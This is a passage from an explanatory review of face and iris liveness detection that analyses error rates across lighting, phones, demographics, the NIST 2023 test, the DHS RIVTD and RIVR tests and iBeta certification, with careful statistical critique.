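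It is less clear whether extra wavelengths solve the problem of unfamiliar lenses. A detector tested on one of the five lens types can still learn from the other four, whereas Anand and colleagues removed every lens from training. All the images also came from one custom-built camera, so the results don't show how well the detector would work with another.

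## How do light, camera, capture procedure and the person change the errors?

Cross-dataset tests change the camera, room, people and attack instruments at once, so they can't show how much each affects the errors. Howard and colleagues kept more of these fixed. They had volunteers photograph themselves with three phones in different conditions, then ran commercial detectors on the pictures.

### Nine commercial detectors in three conditions

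The phones were an Apple iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half of the 634 volunteers took pictures in an enclosure, both in office light of 600 to 650 lux (a measure of how much light falls on a surface) and in low light of 0 to 20 lux. A staff member guided them, checked each picture and asked for another if necessary. All the volunteers also used an app that found the face, checked its size and position, and took the picture without help from staff.

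Nine vendors each supplied a passive detector configured for a BPCER of 1%. Failing to give an answer for a picture counted as rejecting it. To meet the benchmark, a detector had to keep its BPCER below 3% on every phone. Seven did so in office light, four with automatic capture, and one in low light.

The table gives each detector's highest BPCER on any phone for the first two conditions, and its BPCER on each phone in low light.

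| Detector | Office light, worst phone | Automatic capture, worst phone | Low light, iPhone | Low light, Pixel | Low light, Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 29% | 31% | 16% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% | 38% | 4% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 48% | 26% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
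| I | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0% |

On the iPhone, detector C rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light. On the Galaxy, it rejected only 4% in low light. Each of the three phones was the worst in low light for three detectors, so the errors depend on the combination of a detector with a particular camera and its image processing.

Each low-light figure comes from roughly 317 pictures, one per volunteer. The 66% therefore has a margin of error of about 5 points, but it is less certain which detectors meet the benchmark. Detector G's 2% on the Galaxy has a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%, and detector I's 5% on the Pixel has one of about 3% to 8%. G was the only detector to meet the benchmark, but in a larger test others might also meet it, or G might miss it.

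Automatic capture lacked staff guidance, but the light was also warmer and came more directly from the front, and the iPhone app cropped faces differently from the Android one. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the missing guidance from the effects of these other changes.

### The prediction for a typical detector

Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the error counts. It works with the odds of a rejection, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of rejecting a real person:

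ln(odds) = baseline + detector effect + phone effect + condition effect

The baseline describes a typical detector in office light. The model adjusts it for each detector and for each phone used with that detector. It then adds separate effects for low light and automatic capture, which are the same for all detectors.

The estimated baseline log-odds are −4.27, or a BPCER of 1.4%. Automatic capture adds 0.70 to the baseline, which doubles the odds and gives a predicted BPCER of 2.8%. Low light adds 1.40 to the baseline, which multiplies the odds by about four and gives 5.4%. A few detectors had very high error rates, so the plain averages over all detectors and phones were much higher, at 4% in office light, 8% with automatic capture and 14% in low light.

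The choice of product mattered about as much as the light. In office light, a detector one standard deviation better than typical would reject 0.3% of people, and one a standard deviation worse would reject 6.3%. The same range for phones is 0.5% to 3.9%. Howard and colleagues describe the variation between phones as almost as large as that between vendors, but on the model's scale, the standard deviation for phones is about two-thirds of that for vendors.

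A single low-light effect describes these nine detectors poorly. Even if detector C's true BPCER on the iPhone in office light were 1%, four times the odds would give about 4%, not 66%. Detector B rejected fewer people in low light on two of the phones. The model also has no term for the volunteer, although all nine detectors processed the same faces and probably made errors on some of the same people. The reported p-values, all below 0.001, therefore probably overstate how reliably the factors of four and two would apply to other products. The direction of the low-light effect is clearer, since eight of the nine detectors had a higher worst-phone BPCER in low light than in office light.

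### Rejected users and accepted attacks

The study included no attacks, so it can't show whether low light made the detectors less secure. Darkness might lower the scores of real faces and attacks alike, so that fewer attacks get through, but it might also hide print dots and other traces, letting more through. A detector that accepted every picture would have met the benchmark in all three conditions, so detector G's good results show only that it is convenient for real users.

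Howard and colleagues see an indirect risk to security. Nearly everyone who uses an identity check is genuine, so an operator whose detector rejects many people in the dark may loosen the threshold to stop the complaints. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the detector will accept more attacks in good light too.

### Noise, blur and compression in iris images

Iris cameras have their own near-infrared lamps, so a dark room should affect them less than it affects a phone's selfie camera. But an iris image can still be noisy, out of focus or heavily compressed. Most of the foundation models that Anand and colleagues tested also failed when the light changed from infrared to visible.

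Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested how this affects three small networks, each with at most 0.26 million weights. Patch-ABMIL splits the image into patches and combines them using learned weights, and the other two are transformers. The researchers trained all three from scratch on only 960 images. They kept the thresholds chosen on clean validation images, as in their test on unfamiliar lenses, but added random noise, blur or JPEG compression to the test images, each at two strengths. The table gives the average over all these versions for lenses of familiar types and, for comparison, the result for unfamiliar lenses in clean images.

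| Network | APCER, clean | APCER, degraded | BPCER, clean | BPCER, degraded | APCER, unfamiliar lenses, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-ABMIL | 36.0% | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.7% | 66.5% |
| Compact-TransMIL | 34.8% | 33.9% | 30.9% | 34.4% | 53.6% |
| ZACH-ViT | 30.6% | 32.1% | 32.4% | 33.0% | 47.7% |

Degrading the images changed these averages by at most 3.5 points, which is similar to the variation between training runs. Unfamiliar lenses raised APCER by 17 to 30 points.

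This doesn't show that iris detectors in general can cope with poor images. The three networks were already wrong about a third of the time, so they may have made little use of the fine texture that noise and blur destroy. D-NetPAD, by contrast, missed few attacks in clean images but about 40% after Sharma and Ross added noise. Some kinds of damage may also have raised the error while others lowered it, which averaging could hide. The standard deviation of ZACH-ViT's APCER on familiar lenses rose from 3.1 to 7.7 points with degraded images.

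### Men and women

To compare errors between groups of people, researchers need datasets that record characteristics such as gender, and most attack datasets don't. In *Fairness in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2022) combined six public collections with 947 people. Five annotators labelled each person's gender, and visible features such as glasses and beards, by majority vote.

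*Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?* (2023) tests four detectors trained on both men and women: a hand-designed texture detector using local binary patterns (LBP), ResNet50, DeepPixBiS, and LMFD-PAD, a network that processes both colours and frequencies. The test set has 53,827 images of men and 19,042 of women. Most are video frames, 20 from each video, so they are far from independent. The last column of the table therefore gives a rough 95% margin for the gap, counting every 20 images as one observation.

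| Detector | Equal error rate, men | Equal error rate, women | Gap, points | Rough margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBP | 11.1% | 17.7% | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| ResNet50 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepPixBiS | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| LMFD-PAD | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Only the LBP detector's gap is clearly larger than its margin. The other three gaps are in the same direction, but they are not independent confirmation because all the detectors processed the same images. Many people appear in several videos, so the true margins are probably wider.

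When one gender was missing from the training data, the gap between men and women was larger for the three neural networks but shrank to 3.6 points or less for the LBP detector. Neural networks trained only on men had equal error rates of 1.3% to 3.0% on men and 3.5% to 5.9% on women, gaps that exceed the rough margins. Those trained only on women did worse on both, with error rates of 7.5% to 10.6% on women and 9.9% to 13.1% on men. Fang and colleagues suggest that networks learn better features from men, but a simpler explanation is that the training set had about twice as many images of men.

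An equal error rate gives each group its own threshold, but in practice men and women share one. For the detectors trained on images of both, a threshold set on women's images led to more wrong rejections than one set on men's. This suggests that attacks showing women require a stricter threshold to catch the same share. If an operator sets the threshold mostly on images of men, more attacks showing women may get through.

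The paper also tries to measure fairness at a shared threshold with a single number. An earlier measure, the fairness discrepancy rate, subtracts the average of the APCER and BPCER gaps from 1, so a detector with the same error rates for every group scores 1 even if it is very inaccurate. Fang and colleagues proposed accuracy balanced fairness (ABF) to correct this:

ABF = 1 − ½ × [APCER gap / (1 − highest APCER) + BPCER gap / (1 − highest BPCER)]

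Suppose two detectors have no BPCER gap between two groups. The first accepts 10% of attacks in one group and 15% in the other, and the second accepts 60% and 65%. The older measure is 0.975 for both detectors, while ABF is 0.97 for the first and 0.93 for the second. But a detector with no BPCER gap that accepts 65% of attacks in both groups still has a perfect ABF of 1. ABF penalises poor accuracy only when error rates differ between groups, so readers still need the separate error rates.

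Fang and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps with FairSWAP, which swaps small patches between training images of different groups. The swaps are meant to stop a network from using facial appearance as a clue. FairSWAP cut the LBP detector's gap from 6.6 to 2.8 points. For ResNet50, it lowered the error for both men and women by about 0.7 points but left the gap unchanged.

An earlier study, *Demographic Bias in Presentation Attack Detection of Iris Recognition Systems* (Fang, Damer and colleagues, 2020), compared men and women in NDCLD13, the Notre Dame collection of textured lenses. The test set has 500 bona fide images of each gender, including images with clear lenses, but 370 attack images of men and 130 of women. All three detectors in the table were trained on both genders.

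| Detector | Attacks accepted, men | Attacks accepted, women | Bona fide rejected, men | Bona fide rejected, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBP | 12.7% | 8.5% | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 8.1% | 9.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| VGG-16 features | 12.4% | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that these detectors protect women significantly less than men. With VGG-16 features, the detector accepted 46 of 370 attacks by men and 21 of 130 by women, a gap of 3.7 points with a margin of error of about 7, even if every image is independent. MobileNet's gap is smaller, and the LBP detector accepted a smaller share of women's attacks than of men's. The only large gap is in the LBP detector's wrong rejections, which were 11.6 points higher for women, with a margin of about 6, making the system less convenient for them but not less secure.

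Leaving one gender out of training again had much larger effects. The detector with VGG-16 features accepted 70.8% of women's attacks when trained on men, and all of the men's attacks when trained on women. Chance can't explain such differences, but gender may not be the cause. The full training set has only 280 attack images of women, and those images may involve different lenses or cameras from the men's. The detector rejected no real eyes in any of these tests, so a stricter threshold might have caught many of the attacks while rejecting few real eyes.

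### Glasses, beards and makeup

In their 2022 study, Fang and colleagues also compared faces with and without glasses, beards or a fringe. For ResNet50 trained on everyone, the equal error rate was 2.9% with one of these features and 2.0% without. DeepPixBiS had a slightly lower error rate with them, 1.2% compared with 1.3%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that every detector protects these people less.

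Training data made a bigger difference here too. When trained only on uncovered faces, the three neural networks had error rates of 4.8% to 6.1% on such faces, but 8.9% to 11.4% on people with glasses, beards or a fringe. Developers who leave these people out of the training data can expect more errors on them.

DeepPixBiS and LMFD-PAD had roughly twice the error for people wearing makeup, while ResNet50 had the same error with or without it. Makeup, beards and gender overlap too much in the dataset to tell which of them caused the difference.

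### Skin tone and ethnic group

Darker skin reflects less light, which could leave a detector with less texture to examine, especially in a dark room. Howard and colleagues measured their volunteers' skin tone with a colour meter, but their paper gives no error rates by skin tone.

In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) used CeFA, a dataset with 500 African, 500 Central Asian and 500 East Asian participants. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on African and East Asian participants and on mask attacks, but not on any Central Asian participants.

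| Network | BPCER, African | BPCER, East Asian | BPCER, Central Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% |

The gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 points between African and East Asian participants mean little, because the test included only about 100 people from each group. The error for the Central Asian group is far too large to be chance. Even if each of the 500 people counts as one observation, the interval for ResNet18 is about 8% to 13%. But ResNet18's equal error rate on the test with the new group was only 1.9%, so most of the problem was a shift in scores that a new threshold could correct.

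The labels may also be wrong. ResNet18's 10.44% corresponds to 3,131 rejections among about 30,000 supposedly bona fide images, or 60 images for each Central Asian participant. But the whole dataset has about 60 images per participant, and three of each person's four recording sessions were attacks. The researchers may therefore have counted prints and replays as bona fide, in which case the 10.44% is not the share of real people rejected.

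Ntung and colleagues report that DeiT-S reduced the gap between African and East Asian participants by 83% compared with an older detector. That figure comes from comparing a gap in ACER with a gap in accuracy, which are different measures. They planned significance tests but don't report the results.

The older detector comes from Ndibwile, Landon and Tuyisenge (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Local Binary Patterns*. They reduced its accuracy gap between African and East Asian participants from 3.07 to 0.75 points by adjusting contrast and brightness differently for each ethnic group and giving each group its own threshold. A system using this method would have to know or guess the user's ethnic group before making its decision. They used McNemar's test and found no significant differences between groups, but that test is for paired results, such as those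 of two detectors on the same images, and these groups contain different people.

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies and accounted for chance most carefully. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, they asked 3,991 people across the United States to try five commercial identity checks on their own phones, and recorded how often each product rejected a genuine user for any reason.

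If researchers compare enough groups, one will probably look unusual by chance. To allow for this, Fatima and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of participants with replacement, recalculated every group's error rate in each sample, and recorded the largest change in any group. They set a margin that this change exceeded in only 2.5% of the samples. A product counts as inequitable if any group's error rate differs from the product's overall rate by more than this margin.

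| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin, points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |

The fifth product, Hedgehog, rejected 53.1% of genuine users. A group within the margin can still have a higher error rate than others. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, and its error rate was close to the upper limit for Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog. With more participants, the margins would be narrower and some of these gaps might turn out to be real.

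A rejection could come from any part of the check, so none of the gaps can be attributed to the attack detectors alone. Fatima and colleagues also left out people who gave up before trying all five products, which may have made the error rates look lower than they are. They list no age group among the exceptions, but Biometric Update reports that in US government tests, 10 of 12 combinations involving active detectors rejected older users significantly more often.

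## How do commercial face detectors do in independent tests?

Companies that sell face detectors rarely publish a list of their training images, so a buyer who tests a product on a public dataset can't tell whether the result is in-dataset or cross-dataset. A company may well have trained on every public dataset, and its product could then do well on all of them but still fail on customers' phones.

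Testers can avoid this problem by using sequestered data, images that they collect or obtain privately and never give to developers. Companies submit their software, and the testers run it. This protection weakens if developers can submit many versions and see each score, because they can then tune a product to images they have never seen. Ngan and colleagues at NIST accepted at most two algorithms from each developer and sent a report card after each algorithm had finished.

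NIST kept its test images hidden from developers, but every attack instrument in the test had already appeared in public documents, so developers could have prepared for all of them.

### The NIST test of 2023

NIST accepted entries in January and February 2023, so the products it tested are now more than three years old. The 82 algorithms came from 45 developers. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also had a separate function for detecting concealment, which NIST calls evasion.

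The test covered nine types of attack. NIST had intended to keep all nine secret, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. After seeing the results, it named the three types that several developers detected well: prints and screen replays, silicone masks, and protective masks such as surgical masks. It published error rates for the other six but identified them only by number.

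The table gives the best results for impersonation in still images. The brackets contain NIST's label for each algorithm, which combines the developer's name with a number.

| Attack | Images | Lowest APCER at a BPCER of 1% | Lowest BPCER at an APCER of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1,119 | 7% (kakao-001) | 6.9% (iproov-000) |
| Silicone masks | 207 | 0% (stcon-001) | 0.03% (stcon-001) |
| Type 4 | 619 | 13% (cyberlink-002) | 20.0% (aware-001) |
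| Type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% (cyberlink-002) | 1.2% (cyberlink-002) |
| Prints and replays | 1,417 | 0% (four algorithms) | 0.01% (idrnd-001) |
| Prints and replays, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% (idrnd-001) | 0.6% (idrnd-001) |

No algorithm was best against every attack. For Types 1 and 4, the best algorithm also depended on which error rate NIST held fixed. An operator who buys one product will therefore do worse than these figures on at least some rows of the table. Each figure is also the best of 82 results on the same images, so it slightly overstates performance.

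Prints and replays were easy to detect when the picture showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. The zoomed images cropped these out, and every algorithm's error rate rose, in some cases by a lot. The algorithms had evidently been using the surroundings as well as the face, as a network does when it learns to recognise a screen bezel.

The results for concealment were mostly worse. On the same 619 Type 4 images, NIST found that the algorithm cyberlink-002 missed 13% when looking for impersonation, while every algorithm in the concealment task missed at least 62%, both at a BPCER of 1%. Cyberlink-002 took part in both tasks, so its concealment function must have missed more than four times as many images as its impersonation function. Ngan and colleagues see such differences as evidence that the two functions target different attacks. An agency that checks faces against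 a watchlist would therefore learn little from a vendor's impersonation results.

The testers also tried combining algorithms. Each algorithm gives an image a score from −1 (certainly bona fide) to +1 (certainly an attack), and the simplest way to combine algorithms is to add their scores. Suppose four algorithms give an attack scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. With a threshold of zero, the fourth alone would miss the attack, but the scores sum to 1.2, so the combined system catches it. Adding scores can also let the system accept a real person whom one algorithm would have rejected. It helps most when the algorithms make different mistakes, and the changing names in the table suggest that they do.

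Summing the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm in every impersonation category and most concealment categories. If NIST chose the four by their results on these same images, the advantage would probably be a little smaller on new ones. An operator would also have to license and run four products.

Many algorithms made fewer errors on video than on a single still from the same recording. But the impersonation task had only 79 attack videos, ten of which showed silicone masks. An algorithm that detected all ten masks could still have a true miss rate of up to 26% for that type of attack.

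Ngan and colleagues also compared wrong rejections by race and sex, setting each algorithm's threshold to reject about 3% of white men. The differences varied by algorithm, and no group did consistently worse.

The pictures were fairly easy to classify. Each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression, roughly in the centre of the frame, photographed by a colour camera in a fixed position. People who verify their identity at home hold the phone themselves, sometimes in low light or with automatic capture, conditions that raised the error rates in the test by Howard and colleagues.

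### Volunteers and phones in Maryland

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs scenario tests of remote identity checks at the Maryland Test Facility. Results from the first series, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), came out in 2024. The attack-detection part covered six active and 15 passive systems, with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

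The passive systems generally rejected far fewer real users than the active ones. The median passive system accepted all of them, though the worst accepted only 62%. The active systems accepted between 41% and 94%, with a median of 85%. Part of this gap exists because users of an active system have to understand an instruction and carry it out in time.

Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but another system had an error rate of 88% on prints and screens, compared with a median of 2%. At a BPCER of 1%, four of the algorithms in NIST's test had missed none of the 1,417 prints and replays that showed the edges and hands. Some commercial products could therefore already detect these attacks well, but a buyer could not assume that any particular product would.

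A detector can also stop every attack because its decision threshold is strict. Of the two passive systems that stopped every attack, one missed the department's usability threshold on all three phones tested. The other, from ID R&D, met it on more than one phone (Biometric Update, *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*).

Another vendor, Paravision, had the opposite problem, with a system that accepted 3.3% of attacks, just over the 3% limit. Joey Pritikin, the company's product chief, says in Biometric Update's *Paravision builds on RIVTD success with Liveness 2.0 release* that the threshold it had recommended may have favoured usability too much. If so, some of the differences between products in RIVTD reflect the vendors' choice of threshold and not how well their software separates attacks from real faces. Readers can't tell these two causes apart from a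 table with one APCER and one BPCER per product.

### Eighteen systems in RIVR

The follow-up, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), ran in 2025, and its attack detection results came out in 2026. The department set a minimum threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure. It tested 12 passive and six active systems and again withheld the vendors' names.

Eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for BPCER, and three of these reached the goal. Only one met the threshold for APCER, and two others came close, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Most passive systems were convenient enough for real users but let too many attacks through. The six active systems were more evenly split between the two measures. Two met the BPCER threshold, and three met at least the APCER threshold.

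Several vendors have since identified themselves. The table shows the three systems with the most notable results.

| System | Vendor | Kind | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P 9 | Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| PAD-A 5 | Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| PAD-A 2 | Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |

The first two met every threshold. Identy.io's system accepted no attacks, the best security result of all 18, but exceeded the 5% BPCER limit by one percentage point. Idemia passed with an APCER of 3.3%, the same rate that exceeded the limit for Paravision in RIVTD, so passing results from the two rounds are not directly comparable.

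Whether Paravision's or Identy.io's system is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If we again assume that one session in 1,000 is an attack, with the same mix of attacks as in the test, then in a million sessions Identy.io's system would reject about 60,000 honest users and Paravision's fewer than 5,000. Identy.io's would stop the 17 attacks that Paravision's let through, with at least 3,200 extra rejections for each one. A bank that loses a large sum to each successful fraud and can offer rejected customers a second try might accept this, but for most other services the added security doesn't seem worth so many rejections.

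The attacks fell into three classes by the effort and skill they require, from class A, which requires little of either, to class C, which requires the most. This order can differ from how hard the attacks are for a given detector to stop, as the results for the company Aware show. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system stopped all attacks in classes A and B, and that its passive system stopped all those in class C. Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the APCER threshold, so Aware's passive system did not meet it, and the attacks it accepted must all have been in class A or B.

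Aware's announcement also shows why vendors' own accounts are a poor guide. Both of its statements may be accurate, but each covers only the classes in which a system had a clean record. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* similarly reports that Identy.io based its claim of success on its APCER and its user satisfaction score, which was the highest among the active systems. As long as the official results are anonymous, companies with good results can come forward and the rest can stay silent, so a buyer may never learn that a product on offer was among the worst.

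The US Department of Homeland Security plans to publish named results from the third round of its RIVR tests (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*). The second round, RIVR-2, has benchmarks for document checks, selfie matching, presentation attacks and deepfakes. It uses harder datasets than the first round, so a worse result in RIVR-2 doesn't necessarily mean that a system has got worse.

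Universities also run independent tests. *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) covers one that the Center for Identification Technology Research organised with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

### Older users

In RIVTD, active systems failed for 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and for 20% of those aged 46 and over. Chance is unlikely to explain this 11-point gap, because the margin of error would be about 10 points even with only 100 people in each group.

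The problem seems to have continued in RIVR, where Paravision says the department again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems. Paravision sells a passive product, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its account is consistent with the department's earlier finding.

One plausible cause is that active checks require the user to do more. Someone who reads the instruction late, or moves the phone when it should stay still, may fail even though the software judges the face correctly. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* notes that the active systems in RIVR were tested on live participants instead of pre-collected images, so such mistakes could count against them. If this is the main cause, clearer instructions and more time would help, but training on more photographs of older people would not.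 If the age difference came from the face images themselves, it should also appear in passive systems. Paravision reports stable results across age groups for its passive system, but that is only one product.

### What a laboratory certificate covers

Many vendors advertise a letter from iBeta, a US laboratory that tests products against ISO/IEC 30107-3. One such letter reports an APCER of 0% for five kinds of attack, with 150 tries each. This result is compatible with RIVR's, in which 11 of 12 passive systems accepted too many attacks.

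Luck could explain some of the difference, but how much depends on the number of separate objects in the laboratory test. A product that accepts 1.7% of attacks of every kind, like the best passive system in RIVR, would have about a three in a million chance of making no errors if all 750 attempts were independent. If the laboratory instead used 75 objects ten times each, and the product always gave the same answer for the same object, that chance would be 28%.

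A bigger reason is that the attacks differ. iBeta's Levels 1 and 2 correspond roughly to classes A and B in RIVR, so a letter for these levels contains no evidence about class C. Even within a class, the laboratory tests only the kinds of attack it has chosen. In NIST's tests, the best algorithms missed no prints or replays with visible edges but missed at least 13% of Type 4 attacks. A laboratory that tested only those prints and replays could therefore truthfully certify a product that does badly on Type 4 attacks.

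A certificate also applies only to the software version and devices that the laboratory tested. In RIVTD, the model of phone significantly affected both security and convenience. A vendor may also change the threshold or release a new version after certification testing. A company whose product fails has no letter to publish, so the published letters cover only products that passed.

Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* similarly treats iBeta as a baseline check of a product and RIVR as a guide for buyers. Paravision has reason to promote RIVR, where it holds the best passive result, but the distinction seems fair. An iBeta certificate can establish that a product stops certain common attacks, but it can't rank two products that both have a score of zero. The certificate is still useful, because at least one system in RIVTD missed most prints and screens.

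The public letter also leaves out BPCER, so readers can't tell whether a product achieved a low APCER by rejecting many genuine users. A detector that rejected everyone would have an APCER of 0%. In NIST's Type 4 results, the best algorithm could hold APCER to 1% only by rejecting 20% of bona fide images. Even a BPCER measured in the laboratory may not hold for ordinary users. Identy.io's face software made no errors of either kind in iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests, but RIVR then measured a BPCER of 6%.
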